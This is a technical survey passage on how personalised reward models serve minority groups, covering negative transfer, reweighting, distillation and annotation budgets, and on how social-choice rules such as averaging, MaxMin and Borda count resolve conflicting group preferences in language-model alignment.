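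Negative transfer is also more likely when the target, here the minority group, has plenty of its own data, according to *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022). In the earlier example, the shared model that left out citations had a squared error of about 0.27. A separate model trained on N_u comparisons from the group would have an error of about 1,000/N_u, so sharing helps until the group has about 3,700 comparisons and hurts after that. Small groups may thus have the least accurate models and still gain the most from sharing. In Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematics results, separate models served the minority better only when it supplied 15% or 20% of the data, which fits this pattern, but the results were erratic.

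*Deep transfer learning for image classification* adds that negative transfer cannot happen when the target has no labelled data, because even a bad method beats guessing. That need not hold for preferences, because a model trained on people with opposite tastes can do worse than guessing. For example, the pooled model of Chakraborty and colleagues correctly predicted only 42% of the smaller group's choices.

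Negative transfer and genuine conflict can each occur without the other. Groups with opposite preferences about response length can still improve each other's models, while a group that values citations can end up with a worse model by sharing with groups that are indifferent to them. Better modeling can eliminate negative transfer, but groups in genuine conflict would still disagree even if their models were perfect.

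### The majority's comparisons determine the dimensions

The usual loss averages over comparisons, so a model with too few dimensions to represent everything people care about leaves out the value that affects that average least.

In the earlier example, nine groups have 11,000 comparisons each and a tenth has 1,000. All ten value accuracy. Suppose the large groups have weights of 0.1 or −0.1 on brevity and none on citations, while the tenth has a weight of 0.5 on citations and none on brevity. A model with two dimensions will keep accuracy and can keep only one of brevity and citations.

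| Dimension left out | Squared error added for each large group | Squared error added for the tenth group | Average over comparisons | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| Citations | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. It leaves out citations rather than brevity because leaving out citations raises that average only a quarter as much. But leaving out citations raises the tenth group's loss 25 times as much as leaving out brevity would raise any other group's. If training gave each group equal weight in the average, it would keep citations and leave out brevity.

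### Too few dimensions

A third dimension would remove the competition in this example, although the tenth group would still need enough data to learn that dimension. K has to stay below the number of groups, but *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) warns that tasks can interfere with each other if the shared part of a model is too small.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows that the total information a shared representation provides about all the tasks is at most its capacity plus the overlap between the tasks. If two groups always make the same choice, or always make opposite choices, one bit predicts both, since either group's choice reveals the other's. Two groups whose choices are unrelated need two bits. By this measure, unrelated concerns strain a shared representation more than opposite tastes do.

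Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether a larger model solves the problem. In the image-classification experiments of *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021), larger models had less interference and more useful transfer, with diminishing returns. In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023), which uses data about connected items, the most harmful source task remained harmful as the model grew. Raising K is worth trying but may not help.

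### Updates that pull in opposite directions

Groups can also interfere with each other during training. Suppose a model has one column for length, and both groups start with a weight of 0.5 on it. Each training step moves the column towards short answers when the majority picks a short one, and back when the minority picks a long one. With nine majority comparisons for every minority one, the column soon represents brevity.

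The minority's comparisons also change its own weight. Once the column represents brevity, each choice of a long answer lowers that weight. If weights can be negative and training lasts long enough, the weight becomes negative, after which both groups' choices move the column in the same direction and the interference ends. But a small group's weight is updated rarely, so training may end before the sign changes. If weights cannot be negative, the minority's weight stops at zero and the model treats the group as indifferent to length.

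A similar problem can arise when developers train the language model itself. Some methods reinforce answers whose reward is above an average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, warn that this can suppress rarer preferences if groups have different typical rewards. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 for the majority, 0.3 for the minority and 0.75 for the two combined. An answer that the minority scores at 0.4 is above the minority's average, but training would discourage it because it is below the combined average.

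The proposed remedy is to use each group's own past average. On a film-recommendation task with four options, this raised accuracy from 63.79% to 65.77%, but that figure covers all users, so it doesn't show what minorities gained. The problem arises only when averages mix groups. In the standard method as the paper defines it, each average covers several answers for the same user, so differences between groups' typical rewards already cancel.

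### Minority users in simulated data

*PAFO* provides the most direct measurements of how personalised reward models perform for minorities. It uses simulated users from two datasets, PersonalLLM and DSP. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose choices agree least with other users' choices. In DSP, each prompt has answers in five styles, and each user always prefers the same style. Of these users, 60% prefer academic answers, 25% prefer business answers, and 5% prefer each of the other three styles.

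The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted. VPL infers a hidden description of each user, GPO learns from examples of a user's choices, and P-RLHF learns a vector for each user's ID.

| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
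| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Reweighted | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| Minority specialist | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

VPL and GPO are designed to capture differences between users, but they did little or nothing for the minorities here. Their DSP results are close to what a model would get by ignoring the user. For users with a minority style, the rejected answer is academic or business-like in half of the comparisons. A model that always prefers those two styles gets all of these comparisons wrong. Averaged over the three minority styles, it gets half of the remaining comparisons right, so its overall accuracy is 25%.

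The gaps between minority and majority do not prove negative transfer. On PersonalLLM, the definition of the minority guarantees a gap for any model that ignores who the user is. The missing baseline is a model trained only on the minority's comparisons. *PAFO* reports a "minority specialist", but it starts from a model trained on everybody, so its high accuracy may come partly from the majority's data.

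Some of the results are still strong evidence of negative transfer. GPO on PersonalLLM and the first three models on DSP did far worse than chance. Sharing must have hurt these users unless models trained only on their choices would have done equally badly, which seems unlikely because the choices follow a fixed rule. VPL's 50.33% on PersonalLLM is more ambiguous because it is close to chance. P-RLHF did much better on the same data, so the failures come from particular methods rather than from personalisation in general.

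### Reweighting

The simplest remedy is to multiply the minority's part of the loss by a number greater than one. Like LoRe's equal weighting of people, this gives the minority more influence over the dimensions, but it also amplifies the noise in the minority's choices and adds no information.

Reweighting also wastes some of the majority's data. If all comparisons are equally noisy, a weighted dataset is worth about (Σv)²/Σv² ordinary comparisons for estimating what everyone shares, where v is the weight on each comparison. Suppose a minority supplies 500 of 50,000 comparisons, and a developer weights each of those 500 by 99 so that the two groups count equally. The dataset is then worth about 2,000 ordinary comparisons. If the minority supplied 15% of the data, equal influence would require a weight of about 5.7, and the dataset would lose roughly half its value.

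*PAFO* tested a much milder version, with weights of 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. Even at 1.3, a minority with 15% of the data has only 19% of the influence. Compared with P-RLHF, reweighting raised minority accuracy by about three points on each dataset and lowered majority accuracy by two points on DSP. The researchers selected the weight that did best for the majority while still improving fairness, so these results do not show how much a larger weight could have helped the minority.

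### Specialising, then distilling

PAFO starts with a model trained on everyone's data and with minority specialists derived from that model. The specialists predict minority choices well but lose much of what the original model learned about the majority's preferences. On DSP, the specialist's accuracy for the majority fell to 49.41%.

The next stage combines the models through distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the predictions of others. The final model starts as a copy of a minority specialist and trains on everybody's comparisons. For each comparison, it learns from both the user's choice and the probability that the model for the user's group assigns to it. If the specialist assigns 95% to the choice in one comparison and 55% to the choice in another, the final model can learn that the first preference is stronger, which it couldn't learn from the choices alone.

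The final model's minority accuracy was 75.00% on PersonalLLM and 74.47% on DSP. Its majority accuracy on DSP was 78.72%, almost the same as the pooled model's. In one example, a user who liked literary answers asked for three things a job hunter needs. P-RLHF scored a rhyming answer 3.8 points below a conventional list, while PAFO scored it 0.7 points above the list.

PAFO's advantage over reweighting is less certain for minorities. The published percentages imply test sets of 300 minority comparisons on PersonalLLM and 1,500 on DSP, so PAFO predicted five more choices correctly on PersonalLLM and 26 more on DSP. Either difference could be due to chance. On DSP, PAFO's clearer benefit is avoiding the majority's two-point loss.

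Distillation also loses much of what the specialists learned. Minority accuracy fell 12 points on PersonalLLM and eight on DSP between the specialist and the final model. A developer who knows each user's group could use the specialist for the minority and the original model for everyone else, which would give accuracies of 86.67% and 89.29% on PersonalLLM. PAFO's main benefit is that it needs group labels only during training.

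*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) similarly uses models of two groups to guide a single model, with real ratings of emotional-support conversations. A user belongs to the minority if at most 60% of their ratings are high. Both groups more often gave high ratings to replies focused on emotions than to replies focused on information and advice (94% against 91% in the majority, and 44% against 33% in the minority). This minority is harder to please but prefers the same kind of reply as the majority, so a method that helps it might not help a group with opposite tastes.

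### Collecting comparisons where they are most needed

More comparisons from the minority add information, which reweighting cannot do, but they cost money. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited budget when an AI model guesses everyone's choices and people can correct only some of the guesses. Their method, WAPA, gives each possible question a priority of roughly

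(estimated error in the guess) × (importance of the person) × (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

U measures how accurate the person's labels already are, with a maximum of 1, and ρ controls how much the method favours people with inaccurate labels. When ρ is −5, a question for someone with a U of 0.75 counts about twice as much as an equally useful question for someone with a U of 0.90.

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on simulated people and replaced 20% of the AI's guesses with true labels. Doubling the importance of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with no extra priority for inaccurate labels, gave that tenth more than a third of the budget for true labels. Label accuracy for that tenth rose by nine to ten points, but average accuracy fell both for everyone and for the worst-served tenth. Setting ρ to −5 recovered some of those losses.

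The choice of whom to favour mattered much less after training. On two of the collections, it changed the trained model's scores by no more than 0.13 points for people in the training data. WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points. Finding the AI's mistakes apparently helped more than deciding whom to fix them for first, perhaps because the model also learned about other people from one person's labels.

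WAPA could still overlook a minority whose preferences AI models consistently mispredict, because it estimates errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. Suppose all four models assign a 95% probability to someone preferring an answer that the person actually dislikes. The estimated squared error is about 0.05, although the true error is 0.90. A pair on which the models are evenly split has an estimated error of 0.25 and would get five times the priority. Using part of the budget for random questions to each group would help reveal such mistakes.

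### Models that fall back on a group's own data

Developers can also let each group depart from the shared dimensions when its own data justify it. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, do this by minimising

Σ_u N_u · [ Loss_u(θ_u) + λ_u · ‖θ_u − B w_u‖ ], with λ_u = c · √(d / N_u)

The penalty grows with the distance between a group's parameters and the shared model, not with the square of that distance, so its pull does not get stronger as the group moves away. In the simplest case, estimating an average, the penalty moves the group's own estimate towards the shared value by at most λ_u. If the two are closer than λ_u, the group gets exactly the shared value.

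In the earlier example, partial pooling moved the minority's weight on brevity from −0.5 to 0.22, towards a common weight of 0.4. With λ_u at 0.3, this method would give −0.2, which has the right sign. With a quarter as many comparisons, λ_u would double and the estimate would be 0.1. A very small group can therefore still get a weight with the wrong sign.

Duan and Wang prove that each group's error is at most a constant multiple of a separate model's, even if the shared structure is wrong. But a separate model's error is large when a group has little data. The theorem for shared dimensions also assumes that the groups are equal in size and that each has more comparisons than a multiple of K · d. With five dimensions and 4,096 features, K · d is over 20,000.

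In *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, Tian, Gu and Feng (2023) improve the guarantee. By their comparison, the worst-case error of Duan and Wang's method can be K times that of separate models, and their own methods remove this factor. They also allow a small proportion of groups to be completely unlike the rest and extend the results to a family of models that includes logistic regression.

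Duan and Wang's test on real data shows why the right baseline matters. They used phone sensors to detect when each of 30 volunteers was sitting. Separate models were wrong 1.95% of the time and a pooled model 3.48%, so pooling caused negative transfer. Shared dimensions reduced the error to 1.30%, and adding the fallback reduced it to 0.80%. Every volunteer supplied at least 225 training examples for 101 parameters, so the test does not show how the method treats a group with very little data.

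### Limits on detecting useful data

Identifying the helpful groups and using only their data would be better still. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) prove in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that no algorithm can always do this from the data alone, even if the same prediction rule is best for every group.

In a simplified example, a developer wants to know which of two kinds of reply a group prefers. Ten outsiders strongly share the group's preference and always choose accordingly, while another 800 are almost indifferent. Each person makes three comparisons. By chance, about 100 of the indifferent people will choose the first kind every time, and about 100 will always choose the second. The ten raise one of these totals to about 110, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 14, so the totals don't reliably show which kind the group prefers. If the developer knew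 who the ten were, their choices would reveal the group's preference.

Hanneke and Kpotufe show that ranking the sources by how close they are to the target is enough to choose among them nearly optimally. An algorithm can also succeed without a ranking if there is only one other source, or if no more than a fixed fraction of the sources are far from the target. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, extend the negative result to any amount of data per source, but the number of sources must grow exponentially with that amount. The limit is therefore more relevant when thousands of people each provide a few comparisons than when ten groups each provide thousands of comparisons.

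These theorems limit how much improvement an algorithm can guarantee. Harm is not inevitable, since a group can always rely only on its own comparisons. The theorems also do not assume that sources share a small set of dimensions, and such sharing would give an algorithm more structure to use.

A developer has to test the combination of sources that will be used, because sources that help individually can reduce accuracy together. In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, each of several sources improved the target's results on its own, but accuracy began to fall after the researchers combined two or more of them.

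### A test for deciding whether to share

A developer can test for negative transfer directly, one group at a time:

1. Set aside some of the group's comparisons, keeping all of each person's comparisons on the same side of the split.
2. Train a separate model on the rest of the group's data. Start from the same pretrained network as the shared model, tune the penalty on large weights, and train until accuracy on a validation set stops improving.
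3. Train the shared model on the same data plus everyone else's.
4. Compare the two models on the comparisons set aside, and repeat with several random seeds.

Only the test comparisons that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is more accurate. Suppose 60 of 300 comparisons are like this. If the separate model is right on 40 of them and the shared model on 20, the difference of 20 is 2.6 times its standard error of about 7.7, which is good evidence that sharing hurts. A split of 33 to 27 would be inconclusive. With 60 such comparisons, the smallest difference in overall accuracy that the test can reliably detect is about five percentage points, or more if a few people supplied most of the comparisons.

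The developer should also look separately at the minority's comparisons that a model of the majority gets wrong. A shared model can score higher overall because it is better on facts and style, even if it misses the preferences that distinguish the minority.

If sharing hurts, changing one thing at a time can help identify the cause. If a larger K solves the problem, the model lacked a dimension. If reweighting solves it at the same K, the majority's comparisons had crowded out something the minority values. If longer training or allowing negative weights solves it, the groups' updates were probably interfering. If none of these changes works, the minority should get its own model.

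When the result is inconclusive, the developer can reasonably use a fallback model and set the constant c in λ_u by cross-validation on the group's own comparisons. The developer should repeat the test as the group supplies more data, because a shared model that helps a group with 500 comparisons may hurt it once it has 5,000.

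## What a shared representation cannot settle when groups conflict

A developer who serves several groups has to estimate what each group wants and decide what the system should do when the groups want different things. A shared representation can help with the estimates. But even with perfect estimates, the developer would still have to decide, because accurate reward models for groups in genuine conflict would rank the available answers in opposite orders.

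### One conflict and three answers

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group, and users sometimes tell it about a death in the family. Answer a is a secular message of comfort, b is a religious one, and c only expresses sympathy. The first two columns of numbers show each group's true reward for each answer.

| Answer | Majority | Minority | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
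|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two shared dimensions can represent both groups exactly, with opposite weights on one dimension and equal weights on the other. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the original language model, the weighted average picks a. MaxMin, which maximises the reward of the worse-off group, picks c. Separate systems would give each group its favourite, for a reward of 1 each. All three approaches use the same rewards, so improving the reward models would not show which choice is right.

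A pooled model hides the conflict between the groups. The majority prefers a to b with a probability of 88% and the minority with a probability of 12%, which correspond to reward gaps of +2 and −2. Together they choose a about 73% of the time, so the pooled model has a single reward gap of 0.99, which represents a mild preference for a even though both groups have strong preferences.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, for some mixtures of groups, no single Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the pooled choices. The example is one such mixture. The pooled gap is 0.40 between a and c and 0.74 between c and b, so a single reward would need a gap of 1.14 between a and b, but the pooled gap there is 0.99.

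### Levels that comparisons do not fix

Adding 2 to every minority reward makes a, b and c worth 1, 3 and 2.2 to the minority. The gaps between answers stay the same, so the predicted choices do too. But the lower of the two groups' rewards is now 1 for a, −1 for b and 0.2 for c, so MaxMin switches from c to a, the minority's least favourite answer. The weighted average rises by 0.4 for all three answers and still picks a.

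*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that even a large number of comparisons from one person recovers that person's rewards only up to an added constant, so collecting more comparisons would not reveal reward levels. The entropy lemma behind SharedRep-RLHF fails for the same reason. To use MaxMin, a developer must assume something about those levels.

One option is to measure each group's gain over the current system. If the current system always gives a, MaxMin on gains keeps a, because any change would leave the majority worse off. If the system always gives b, the rule keeps b, and if it gives a and b equally often, the rule picks c. Using the current system as the baseline can therefore protect whatever the developer happened to start with, even though it sounds neutral.

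Another option is to set each group's worst answer to zero. Park and colleagues mention one such rule, Nash bargaining, which multiplies everyone's gains over their worst outcomes. Counting the two groups equally, the product is zero for a and b and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 for c, so the rule picks c. Suppose the language model could also produce an offensive answer, d, worth −1 to the majority and −10 to the minority. The product for a becomes 2 × 9 = 18, against 1.2 × 10.2 = 12.2 for c, so the rule now picks a. Adding d changes the choice even though neither group wants it. A language model can produce endless bad answers, so the worst answer is a poor choice of zero. Developers could ask for absolute ratings instead, but people use rating scales differently.

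Averaging also assumes that a unit of reward matters equally to both groups, though it doesn't require their reward levels to be comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer in either group, but that doesn't show that the gap is equally important to them. If each unit mattered three times as much to the minority, the averages would be 0.2 for a and 0.28 for c, and c would win.

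This is an old problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, with working out which rules can be used under each assumption about how people's welfare can be compared. Averaging requires gains and losses in welfare to be comparable across people, while MaxMin requires only levels of welfare to be comparable.

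### Between the average and the minimum

Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that includes both. For N people with rewards r_i, the combined reward of an answer is

Agg_α = (1/α) · log[ (1/N) Σ exp(α · r_i) ]

At α = 0, the formula is replaced by the ordinary average. As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest reward, and as α rises it approaches the highest. The example gives these values:

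| α | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | a |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | −0.73 | 0.20 | a |
| −1 | 0.18 | −0.81 | 0.20 | c |
| −5 | −0.68 | −0.96 | 0.20 | c |
| −∞ | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | c |

The choice changes at an α of about −0.95. The comparisons contain no evidence about whether α should be above or below that value, because α expresses how much priority the worse-off should get.

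Park and colleagues justify the family by six axioms. For example, the rule should treat people symmetrically, and people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. The Pigou–Dalton principle favours moving reward from someone better off to someone worse off. On the usual definition, positive values of α violate it because they favour unequal rewards. Another axiom, translation independence, requires the choice to stay the same if everybody's reward rises by the same amount, but it does not cover a rise for one group alone. If 2 is added to the minority's rewards, the values with α at −1 are 1 for a and 0.39 for c, so the rule switches back to a.

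The theorem for these rules takes the developer's choice of α as given. The trained language model's shortfall, measured by the chosen aggregate, then has the same two main sources as a personal model's. Better estimates of the dimensions and weights therefore help a developer carry out any of the rules. When α is not zero, though, the guarantee can hold only if the form of the reward model rules out shifts like the added 2, because the comparisons can't rule them out.

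### Which aggregates the data can reveal

Shirali and colleagues derive a general result from the problem with levels. They consider rules that compute an answer's combined reward from the groups' rewards for that answer alone, and ask when such a rule would rank answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. Adding a constant to any group's rewards does not change its choices, so it must not change the rule's ranking either. They conclude that, under mild conditions, the rule must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Strictly, it only has to rank answers as a weighted sum does, so the exponential of an average also qualifies. The result excludes MaxMin and the product of rewards, but not rules that also use the rewards for other answers, such as Nash bargaining measured from the worst answer.

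The result leaves averaging as the natural candidate, but a developer cannot always learn the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons do not determine how the average ranks the answers, even with only two groups and two answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer by a gap of 1 and the other 30% prefer the second by a gap of 4. The average gap is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which favours the second answer. But people choose the first 51.7% of the time, as they would if everybody preferred it by 0.07, so a developer cannot tell from the comparisons which answer the average favours.

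The pooled model would pick the first answer here no matter how strongly the 30% felt, because the other 70% alone supply more than half of all the choices. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between answers' features are normally distributed, pooled fitting gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable, so those with the strongest preferences count least.

The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, trains a reward model only to rank each pair as the annotator did, without regard to confidence. It recovers the average's ranking if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. In tests with simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it offers little to a minority in conflict with the majority. Two groups of unequal size with different rewards cannot be symmetric around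 their average, which lies closer to the larger group. In the 70–30 example, the sign estimator would also follow the majority.

Group labels make the average much easier to learn. If p_u is group u's share of the users, the average reward has the parameters

Σ p_u θ_u = B · (Σ p_u w_u)

so a developer with a shared representation only has to average the groups' weights. The shares should describe the people whom the system serves, which may differ from the people who supplied the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues recommend a similar route, which is to fit a reward model for each type of user, average the rewards and relabel the comparisons with the result.

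Shirali and colleagues prove that training the language model directly on choices from every type, without reward models, wastes a great deal of data. With more than three equally common types, and one choice from each type for every pair, any training loss of the kind they study that finds the right answer must discard every pair on which the types' choices differ. Unanimous choices are usable because the odds that everyone picks y rather than y′ equal e raised to the sum of the types' reward gaps. But if two of four types prefer a to b by 2, and the other two prefer b to a by 2, all four would make the same choice only about 2% of the time.

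Recording which choices came from the same person also helps. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal the mix of preference types. MaxMin would still depend on a convention for comparing reward levels across groups.

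If a developer has only one anonymous comparison from each person, the average is out of reach but not entirely so. Suppose each person's rewards lie between 0 and R. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, restate a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on the best guarantee that any method can offer in the worst case. The best fixed mix of answers may give people, on average, up to

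(R/2) · (e^R + 1) / (e^R − 1)

times as much reward as the learned one. This factor is about 2.1 when R is 4 and 5 when R is 10. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. In the three-answer example that mix is simply a, which wins most comparisons with both b and c.

### Averaging

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for averaging in 1955. He showed that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues rely on this result to justify targeting the average. Averaging also accounts for how strongly people feel, unlike a headcount.

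Averaging can make the same people lose every time. If the conflict over a and b recurs on a thousand prompts, the average picks a on all of them, and the minority gets −1 each time. Averaging can avoid this by using weights that don't match the groups' sizes. In the example, the rule picks c once the minority's weight exceeds 40%, and b once it exceeds 60%. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question". But choosing weights this way means giving up the idea that the data select the answer.

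Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers b could choose it every time, and the fitted model would then assign them a strong preference. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators according to how their reports affect the result, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. Their scheme asks people for probabilities over several answers instead of single choices. It might suit paid annotators, but it is hard to imagine charging ordinary users for their feedback.

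### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin prevents a small group from losing every conflict simply because it is small. In the example, it picks c whether the minority makes up 20% of users or 1%. Critics dislike that group size has no effect on the choice. When the choice moves from a to c, each member of the majority loses 0.8 and each member of the minority gains 1.2. With a 99–1 split, the majority's total loss is 66 times the minority's total gain.

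A developer can soften the rule by choosing a moderate α. Ding and colleagues' rule for deciding whose comparisons to collect can be adjusted in a similar way. When it puts enough emphasis on people with inaccurate labels, extra weight for favoured people stops mattering and the rule produces the MaxMin allocation, if that allocation is unique.

Their rule avoids the problem with levels because it compares people by the accuracy of their labels, which means the same thing for everybody. This works for dividing an annotation budget but not for choosing between a and c, since both groups could have perfectly accurate labels and still disagree about the answer.

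### Looking for a compromise

Neither group minds answer c, which makes it attractive even without MaxMin. Pooled reward models already tend to favour such answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that, if data are unlimited and each answer's score can vary freely, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. An answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable can have a high Borda count even if it is few people's favourite.

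Critics object that such answers are bland. Shirali and colleagues give a real example from a survey that asked how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of four options first, although it was no group's favourite. Ranking by the average reward put "not at all likely" first.

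The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. In another example, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes the pooled model's first choice from the second answer to the first. Non-uniform sampling could change the Borda ranking for 20% of 1,519 survey questions. So a developer who wants a compromise should look for one deliberately rather than rely on pooling to find it.

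The objection that compromise answers are bland is weaker when groups really do value the middle option. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, so preferring the first does not reduce the total benefit and spreads it evenly. In the three-answer example, a useful test is whether c beats a coin toss between a and b. The toss gives each group an expected reward of 0, so c, worth 0.2 to each, is better for both. If c were worth −0.2 to each group, both would do better with the toss, and c's only advantage would be predictability.

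A single answer can sometimes include conflicting views. Wu and Bodhwani use the term Overton pluralism for covering the range of views people hold. If asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a model could set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping current access. This suits a request for information but would be out of place in a reply to someone who is grieving.

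### Giving each group its own answer

Serving each group separately does best in the example, with an average reward of 1 instead of 0.6. Brodkey and colleagues make the same point with two equally common types, each of which values a different one of two answers and gives the other no value. Any fixed mix of the answers gives an average of 1/2, while serving each type its favourite gives 1. Separate service also requires no comparison between groups, because each group's favourite depends only on its own ranking. The group weights in a shared representation are most directly useful for serving groups separately.

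However, the system has to identify each user's group. Suppose it gives a or b according to a guess that is right with probability p for members of either group. The average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This beats giving everyone c only if p exceeds 60%, and giving everyone a only if p exceeds 80%. Demographic labels predicted individual judgements poorly in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests, so a developer should not assume that guesses based on them would pass either threshold. A steerable system doesn't need to guess, because it follows a perspective that the user states.

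People also belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, and a separate system for each would have very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one system that conditions on all of a user's memberships. They guarantee that, for every group at once, no fixed mix of answers would beat it by much in comparisons. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix was worth 1.08 times what the group received, against 1.28 times under ordinary Nash learning. If membership is a poor predictor of what people like, though, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single mix served to everyone.

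Giving everybody what they want may also harm them collectively. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that optimising for each user's satisfaction can erode the common ground people need for discussion and increase polarisation. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single system may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

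A developer could personalise only some dimensions, for example by fixing the weight on accuracy for everyone and letting groups differ on tone or length. That seems right for condolences, where a secular and a religious message can coexist without misleading anyone. But somebody has to decide which differences are harmless, and the model needs separate dimensions for accuracy and tone, which preference comparisons alone do not guarantee.

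### When one output affects both groups

Groups cannot each have their own answer when everyone has to live with the same result. Suppose the majority and the minority in the example are two sides of one family, and they ask an assistant to write the text for a memorial service. The rewards for a, b and c might be the same as before, but the service will have only one text. Two personalised assistants could each draft the text that one side prefers, but the family would still have to choose between them. Likewise, a model can discuss car-free streets differently with each resident, but the city can adopt only one street plan.

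Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, study assistants that act for several people at once. They describe the task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy, with weights that come from outside the system. In one test, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model while an engineer tells it to continue, and the executive's instruction takes precedence because of the executive's position. In another, the assistant must find a meeting time for people with different availability. Participants have equal weight, but the time must suit everyone whose attendance is necessary.

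Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models and found that they followed instructions much less reliably when users' requests conflicted. This happened even though the tests supplied the rule for resolving each conflict, so a developer who has settled on a rule still has to check that the system applies it. Yang and colleagues suggest that without an explicit rule, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively, which would be a way of aggregating preferences that presumably nobody would choose.

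An assistant can affect people who don't use it, whom *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) calls non-users, for example by holding information about them or acting in ways that reach them. If an assistant sends a complaint to a user's neighbour, the wording affects the neighbour, who made no comparisons, belongs to no group in the training data and has no row of weights. The average, MaxMin and every rule between them would give the neighbour's interests no weight unless the developer added them by hand.
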